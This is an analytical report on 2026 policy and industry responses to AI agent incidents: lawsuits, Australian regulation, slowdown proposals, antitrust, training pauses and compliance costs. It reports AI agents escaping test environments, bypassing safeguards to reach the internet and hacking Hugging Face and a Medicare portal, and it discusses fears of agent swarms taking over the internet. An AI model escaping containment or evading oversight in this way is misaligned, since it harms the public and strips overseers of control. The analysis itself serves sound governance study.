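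None of these governments had brought a new safety duty into force because of the incidents. US federal agencies had not announced a penalty against OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Senate talks had stalled. Only the EU's response legally bound developers, and it used powers that EU legislators had scheduled two years earlier.

The timing of other measures can also make them look like responses to incidents. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had started work on it well before the Hugging Face attack, but it reached the House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The attack may still have won the bill some supporters.

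The British institute described the incidents as "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute took on a small burden for safety by changing its tests, but that did not oblige any company to do the same.

### California's lawsuit

California's suit could cost a developer more than anything else in the table, although it relies on laws that are not specific to AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. A summary of the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) does not list SB 53 among the grounds for the suit. California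 had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's main allegations are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its safety practices, and obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

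The complaint and OpenAI's account differ on how the company discovered the attack. OpenAI writes that its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. In either version, OpenAI did not notice for days that it had lost control of hundreds of agents.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could reach a much higher total by counting differently, for example by the number of people misled.

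The court orders he wants could matter more than the fines. He has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, and give up any profits from those practices. Vinyas calls the request "somewhat underspecified". An order to isolate test environments better would change little, since OpenAI is already doing this, whereas an order to stop testing its strongest models until a court was satisfied could delay it by months. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, thought the case would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before the trial.

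If California wins, OpenAI will have to pay for risks it imposed on other people, and other developers might take more care if they expected similar suits.

But an order would directly bind only OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people, but a fair point about coordination, because an expensive order would put OpenAI at a disadvantage to rivals with the same problem.

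A less noticed lawsuit would avoid this. On November 12, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order that would place the burden on all five rivals at once. The case is harder to win, however, because private groups can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, a condition that does not apply to the Attorney General.

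### Getting information out of OpenAI

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

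By contrast, OpenAI gave METR's researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they asked for more. But METR could not fine the company and had agreed in advance to let it redact the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. A company has good reason to be more open with a friendly researcher than with a prosecutor who may use the answers against it. Governments that want to impose costs therefore need powers to compel disclosure even from companies that expect to be sued.

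### Lawsuits that began before July

Other states have sued OpenAI, but the incidents explain only part of this. On June 1, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Florida filed what its attorney general called the first state-led suit against the company (Fortune, 2026). The suit accused OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, particularly from children.

Eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. The states would probably have brought much of this litigation even if no agents had gone rogue.

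The incidents did give these states extra arguments. According to Vinyas, most of the suits also include a claim that unsafe testing is unfair or unconscionable. Some of the remedies requested go further than California's, including a stop to testing or developing new models until a third party has verified the safeguards. The stop is only a request so far, but it would impose a large cost, close to that of the halt that most companies left out of their frameworks after Seoul.

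### Australia's plans

Australia is the clearest case of an incident leading to new policy, because the government ordered its review in direct response to the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of Parliament in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). In November the government announced it would set up an AI safety regulator (AAP, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties".

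Australia's plans are less definite than some headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation to "consider" making reporting mandatory and setting deadlines. The review also recommended looking at options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm. The government accepted every recommendation, but agreeing to consider a change does not commit it to a law. New laws would start in 2027 and may include mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

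OpenAI took until September to disclose a breach from June, and mandatory reporting would at least address that kind of delay. But it would cost developers very little, because it only requires disclosure. The new offence could cost them more, because it would give them a reason to prevent incidents as well as report them. Australia can also impose such costs more easily than the United States can, because the leading developers are foreign and Australia has no national lead in AI to protect.

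### What the public wanted

Most Americans were worried about AI by the autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

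But the public had been worried for years. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72 percent of American voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. The questions differ too much to show whether concern has risen or fallen since. But most voters wanted slower development three years before the Hugging Face attack, and Congress passed no safety duties in that time, so a lack of public support can't have been the main obstacle.

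People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast have not agreed to pay more for it or to wait longer for a better model. These polls also don't measure whether people would change their vote over AI.

The November elections don't settle that question either. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but voters had many other reasons to choose between the parties. Majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, so voters had an obvious reason to switch over AI only where the candidates disagreed about it. Even if few people voted with AI in mind, the result may still change AI policy because it changes who runs the committees.

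### Whether five months is long enough

One objection is that laws take longer than this to pass. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and early December, and Congress spent much of that time campaigning. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress took 22 months to pass its main reform of financial regulation. On that schedule, Congress would pass a law responding to the Hugging Face attack in mid-2028.

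Congress can act faster when a bill is already waiting. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had been struggling in Congress, but President Kennedy signed a version of it that October. It imposed a substantive duty on the whole industry by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The FRONTIER Act was also ready when the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, but Congress did not advance it.

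The delay is therefore some evidence, at least in Washington, that a near miss is not enough to make governments readier to impose costs. It is weaker evidence about Australia and California, where governments began to act within weeks of learning what had happened and the results will depend on legislation and court rulings in 2027 or later.

Thalidomide was a near miss only for the United States, since it had injured thousands of babies elsewhere, and millions of people lost their jobs in the financial crisis. No AI incident in 2026 did comparable harm. A worse one might well produce stronger laws, but relying on that for safety means accepting the damage first, and some of the disasters researchers worry about would leave nobody able to pass laws afterwards.

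## Did the 2026 calls for a slowdown lead to joint restraint?

Companies as well as governments could respond to the incidents of 2026. In September, the heads of rival AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training, but each had decided for itself when and for how long. Six companies signed a joint document at the White House, but it set no limit on how fast they could develop AI.

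### From open letters to chief executives

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this was because no lab could trust the others to follow.

In early June 2026, Anthropic returned to the idea of a slowdown. According to Quartz (2026), Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Sloan (2026), in *The architecture of a pause*, quotes Anthropic's view that it would be "good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

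Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, because it thought this would only change who led. It wrote that a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The company promised research on ways to verify a pause. Its conditions were sensible, but so hard to meet that Anthropic could be fairly sure it would not have to stop soon.

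On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

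OpenAI endorsed the statement in similar terms, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the request should be uncontroversial, because companies and governments that wait until they need such tools will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Altman was already a little more specific. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

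Some labs temporarily changed their pace over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" from every frontier developer instead of one-off decisions, and thought the labs still lacked serious controls to prevent accidents.

Then, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for an immediate slowdown for two reasons. First, Amodei argued, AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, although the Hugging Face attack did little damage, a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could do far more. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet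 with a network of hijacked computers, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei had not supported the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so he thought researchers would have had little to study during the extra time. He argues that researchers have plenty to study in today's models.

Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay within hours, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also endorsed it. Endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice from a company, and none of the three had to name a model he would delay as a result.

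### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wants companies to pace themselves by taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not mean that companies should halt training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators a permanent place inside each company | Each company, alone if necessary | Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators |
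| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | Six companies have signed a voluntary commitment with no limit on pace |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible | The United States, other democracies and China | The United States and China have agreed on talks and a warning channel |

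The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Evaluators make promises easier to rely on, though they do not make a safe design any cheaper. METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack, whereas a resident team could notice a broken promise while there was still time to respond. Evaluators inside Anthropic mainly help OpenAI to trust Anthropic. Anthropic does not get the same assurance about OpenAI until OpenAI admits evaluators too, which is why Amodei wants governments to require them everywhere.

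On November 30, in a second essay, Amodei outlined a law to put the plan into effect. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. States could mostly go further than the federal rules, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be sued for harm caused by its negligence.

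The most unusual part is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that finished a model with significantly greater abilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Because each model helps build its successor, this wait can delay the next model and delay the one after that even more, unlike the 45-day wait before release that Senator Warner proposed.

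### How much time would be enough?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well. He also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead over China. These two claims are hard to reconcile. By his own estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies delayed those models by a year or two and Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would be gone.

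He could answer that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they rely partly on American models and chips, and he does want stricter export controls. But his plan would then depend on either an agreement with China or export controls, which the United States has recently both loosened and tightened.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

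Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law but doubts the theory behind it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's progress also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models, and considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. Amodei weakens the case for staying in front by admitting that leading the race speeds it up and that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

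### Why an agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second of Amodei's steps. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those to fix prices or restrict output, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court could condemn a joint decision to delay model releases almost automatically if it saw the delay as a limit on output, or weigh the harm against the benefits if it saw the delay as a safety standard.

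An agreement not to compete is harder to defend on safety grounds than it may seem. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The association argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who said they had to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

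The US government has also treated speed as something companies must compete on. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the parties settled that year. A court could distinguish an AI slowdown from that case, because the car makers delayed a technology that would have protected people, while AI developers would be delaying one that might harm people. But a model that can both find new medicines and break into computers fits both descriptions, and the court would have to decide which one applied.

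Developers have several options that don't require an agreement with each other. A company may slow down alone, and a rival may see this and decide to do the same. Companies may jointly ask the government for a law that slows all of them, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" came close to doing. They may usually share safety research too. But even public statements require care, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for openly inviting their rivals to collude.

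Developers face legal risk if they promise each other to slow down, so a developer that holds back may be the only one to do so.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which did not come. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, refused to give the companies antitrust protection. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

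Some supporters of strong antitrust enforcement also opposed an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed structured talks about safety instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because permission to agree on how fast to compete would benefit a few companies that already lead the market, and customers might pay more for older models. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether existing law can already accommodate genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether the agencies should publish clearer guidance. Guidance would be politically easier than an exemption, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

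One such suit, a class action, alleges that the developers unlawfully agreed to slow down. To get past the first stage, the plaintiffs have to describe facts that suggest an actual agreement, because it is legal for rivals merely to behave alike. The endorsements of September 12 may help them, since several chief executives took the same position within a day. The delays themselves count against an agreement, since they started at different times, had different lengths, and were explained differently. Antitrust class actions commonly take years, so this one probably won't settle the law soon. It can still make company lawyers nervous in the meantime, especially because successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses.

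Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a formal agreement on pace. It doesn't explain why a company would refuse to admit evaluators or to publish its own rule for when to stop, since it can do both alone. If Congress limited the pace of development, the companies would not need an agreement.

### The Joint Commitment of September 29

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump hosted Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House, where they signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, use Trump's title for it, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

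Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers:

1. controls on the company's frontier models;
2. monitoring inside the company;
3. independent audits;
4. oversight by the company's board.

The commitment has no penalty and no deadline. People came to describe it as "morally binding", which in practice means that a company that ignores it risks some embarrassment. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The commitment does leave room for federal legislation later.

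The accord improves on the White House commitments of 2023 in a few ways. xAI signed this time. The accord also includes independent audits, which would cost more than most of the 2023 promises and which California dropped from SB 53 before it passed. Amodei has pointed out that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

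But the commitment is a weak response to calls for a slowdown. A company could carry out all four layers perfectly and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Auditors can find that a company followed its own controls, but the commitment does not say how strict those controls have to be. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this time, and neither did Mistral or any Chinese developer. Nvidia did sign, but it mainly supplies chips to the others and earns more when they build faster.

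### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the first to stop some of its training. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on the pause in August. OpenAI improved the security of its tests, but in September its agents again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). An internal model had bypassed the safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's reported delay was eleven days.

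These pauses show that a leading developer can stop training its strongest models for a while and remain a leader. They are less useful as evidence about restraint, because a developer can pause to repair a fault without agreeing to slow down. OpenAI had a fault to repair and good reasons of its own to do so before a third escape, including the risk of lawsuits.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because no accident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026,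 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay did not affect models already available to customers.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead. Moving a hundred specialists is also a large sacrifice, and it continues after the delay unless they move back.

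The effect on the pace of AI was much smaller. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research throughout, so the model that starts training in January will presumably benefit from what the company learned in November and December. A delay can therefore cost the developer money by postponing sales of its next model, without giving safety researchers much more time before AI becomes dangerous.

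*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland's group expects this to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps doing it while AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
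|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they assume that developers apply the waiting period throughout. The longer version also assumes a start in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

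Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has accepted only 14 days for his own company. This difference may be the clearest evidence of how much delay Anthropic thinks it can bear alone. He presumably thinks the longer wait is worthwhile, since he is asking Congress to require it, but he is willing to accept the extra days only if his rivals do too.

Anthropic's restraint may have partly served its own interests. Stolen weights would cost the company a great deal of money, so it had a business reason to improve security, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. But a company that cared only about revenue could have improved its security while training the model, which makes Anthropic's delay the most convincing voluntary sacrifice in this period. The real test comes in January, when it has to decide whether its security and alignment are good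 enough. Its current safety framework allows it to wait longer but does not require it to, because in February Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

### Progress after the calls

The calls for a slowdown had no visible effect on the industry's output by early December. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. METR reported the same month that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

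At that rate, a time horizon grows by about 7 percent in eleven days and 30 percent in six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic would have given up roughly that much capability if all progress had stopped during the delays. Progress continued, so the true figures are lower.

METR's measurements show that the industry as a whole had not slowed down by November, though they can't yet show what Anthropic's delay achieved, because the model it postponed doesn't exist. METR also calculated from OpenAI's data that one basic measure of progress, how well a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen, had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. So Amodei had described the problem correctly, and ten weeks of agreement among chief executives had not changed it.

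In Gan's model of three competing labs, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. This would roughly match the outcome, though even partial slowing by the others is hard to find. The reported delays were at OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk supported the idea of a slowdown, but no delay was reported at xAI.

### What should a speed limit measure?

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on those limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

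OpenAI and Anthropic now agree on the general approach, and both would judge the pace of development by comparing what a model can do with how well its developer can control it. A developer whose safeguards kept up with its models' abilities could continue. Neither company proposes a fixed schedule or a ban on larger models.

Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is much easier to measure than capabilities, so evaluators could check such a limit without deciding whether a model is dangerous. METR and Anthropic had trouble judging whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which supports his view. The title of METR's November report also warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

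A limit on computing power has the opposite weakness. It applies equally to careful and careless companies, and a company that finds a more efficient way to train can speed up without exceeding it. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a rule that rivals can verify. If two companies must instead agree on whether each other's safeguards are adequate before either slows down, they have many chances to disagree, and each has a commercial reason to judge its own safeguards leniently.

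### A joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic did show some restraint together on one narrow subject. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and the companies had told the US government about them. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

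The companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, but they did not announce a pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The two companies lose little by restricting the findings. Neither earns much from publishing ways to break encryption, and both depend on encryption themselves, so each would probably have kept the details private even if the other had not. The new safeguards may turn away some legitimate researchers, but because both companies are adding them at the same time, they lose few customers to each other. They left the pause out of their statement. It would have required them to give up more, because work on hard mathematics also improves the models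 and attracts attention.

A pause might not have been the right choice in any case. Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

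## How large were the costs that companies were made to bear?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by restricting their findings on cryptography, and developers also gave up little through most of what they promised or had to do from 2023 to 2026. The costs that rivals shared were small, and the larger ones mostly fell on one company at a time.

Annual sales are a convenient scale for comparing these costs. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), and Anthropic's at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

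The table's percentages for delays and shutdowns are upper limits, equal to what a company would have lost if it had sold nothing in the meantime. But these companies kept selling their other models, so they lost much less.

| Commitment, law or decision | Kind of cost | Estimated size | Did rivals bear it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Paperwork and testing | No estimate, mostly staff time | Only those that signed |
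| China's chatbot rules, 2023 | Testing | No estimate, at least 2,000 test questions | Yes, for public chatbots in China |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paperwork, and delay if a model was too dangerous | Mostly staff time, with no known halt | Only those that signed |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2025 | Computing and lost capability | 23.7 percent more computing at first, about 1 percent by 2026 | Some added similar ones by choice |
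| EU duties on the most capable models, 2025 | Paperwork and testing | About 0.003 percent of sales per model, without security or delay | Yes, for models sold in the EU |
| SB 53, 2026 | Paperwork | About 0.003 percent of sales a year | Yes, for all large frontier developers |
| Federal order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Lost capability | 19 days, at most 5 percent of sales | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, 2026 | Computing | About 20 percent overhead | No |
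| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Delay | A reported 11 days, at most 3 percent of sales | No |
| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paperwork and audits | No estimate | Only the six that signed |
| Anthropic's training delay, from November 2026 | Delay | At most 12 percent of sales if it lasts six weeks | No |

### Estimates of compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of what a company invests in building a model. It assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test the model for at least three months, and that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second. It added €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1 million for a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25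 operations and €1.4 million for one at SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The percentage falls as models get bigger because the investment grows much faster than the cost of testing.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used the estimate to argue for them, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. But it estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation, and most of its assumptions raise the estimate. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about €14 million for the larger model, or 0.7 percent of an investment of nearly €2 billion.

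The estimate's omissions are a bigger problem. It leaves out the cost of protecting a model from theft, which the final law requires, and it counts the testers' wages but not the time testing takes. Under the estimate's own assumptions, testing a model trained with 10^26 operations takes more than five months. A company that tests a model during training may lose none of that time, but delaying a finished model by even one month would probably cost far more than the wages.

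In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which has no obvious stake in the matter, estimated the cost of complying with the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports the estimate as roughly $600,000 per system at the start and another $100,000 a year. The most capable models fall under different rules, but the amounts are similar. The EU's Code of Practice gives no figure.

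Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53, but The Future Society's salary figures allow a rough one. If a developer employed the same five people all year to write its framework, transparency reports and quarterly risk summaries, their salaries would total about €1.45 million. That is around 0.003 percent of OpenAI's yearly sales, and even several times that amount would make little difference to a company of that size.

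### Measured costs of safeguards

The best measurements of a safeguard in use come from Anthropic's misuse classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers found that an early version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, more than twice the 10 percent that Leike had thought might be prohibitive. This version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

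A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a much cheaper system. The older one used separate AI models to read every request and answer. The new one starts with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. This takes 3.5 percent of the computing that the older classifiers needed. If those added about 23 percent to the cost of running a model, the new system adds a little under 1 percent.

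The cheaper system was also harder to defeat. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but they found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The fall in refusals looks much smaller against a second measurement of the older design. The new system flagged 0.05 percent of real queries, compared with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham and colleagues set up the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent. All of these researchers worked at Anthropic, which benefits if customers and regulators believe its safeguards impose little burden.

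The average also doesn't show whose requests are blocked. One blocked query in 2,000 hardly matters to most customers, but a biologist might run into the classifiers every day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the biologist gets a weaker answer instead of none.

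OpenAI's monitoring of Astra adds about 20 percent overhead, roughly as much as Anthropic's classifiers did at first. That overhead may fall as the classifiers' did, but following everything an agent does for hours is probably harder than screening for a narrow set of questions about weapons.

### Fines and sales

At $50 billion a year, OpenAI sells about $137 million a day, or $5.7 million an hour.

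| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to sell that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violation, model trained for $100 million | $30 million | 5 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed), three violations lasting 30 days | $90 million | 16 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of yearly sales | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

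SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of computing power, as FPF points out, so they would have grown as training became more expensive. A first violation involving a model trained for $1 billion could have cost a company $100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, however large the model is.

Companies pay fines out of profit, which is much smaller than sales. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent. At that margin and its October sales rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in operating profit in about an hour. A fine of 3 percent of annual sales would be a serious penalty, taking more than a quarter of a year's operating profit. But the EU bases the maximum fine on the previous year's sales, so a fast-growing company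 would pay a smaller share of its current earnings.

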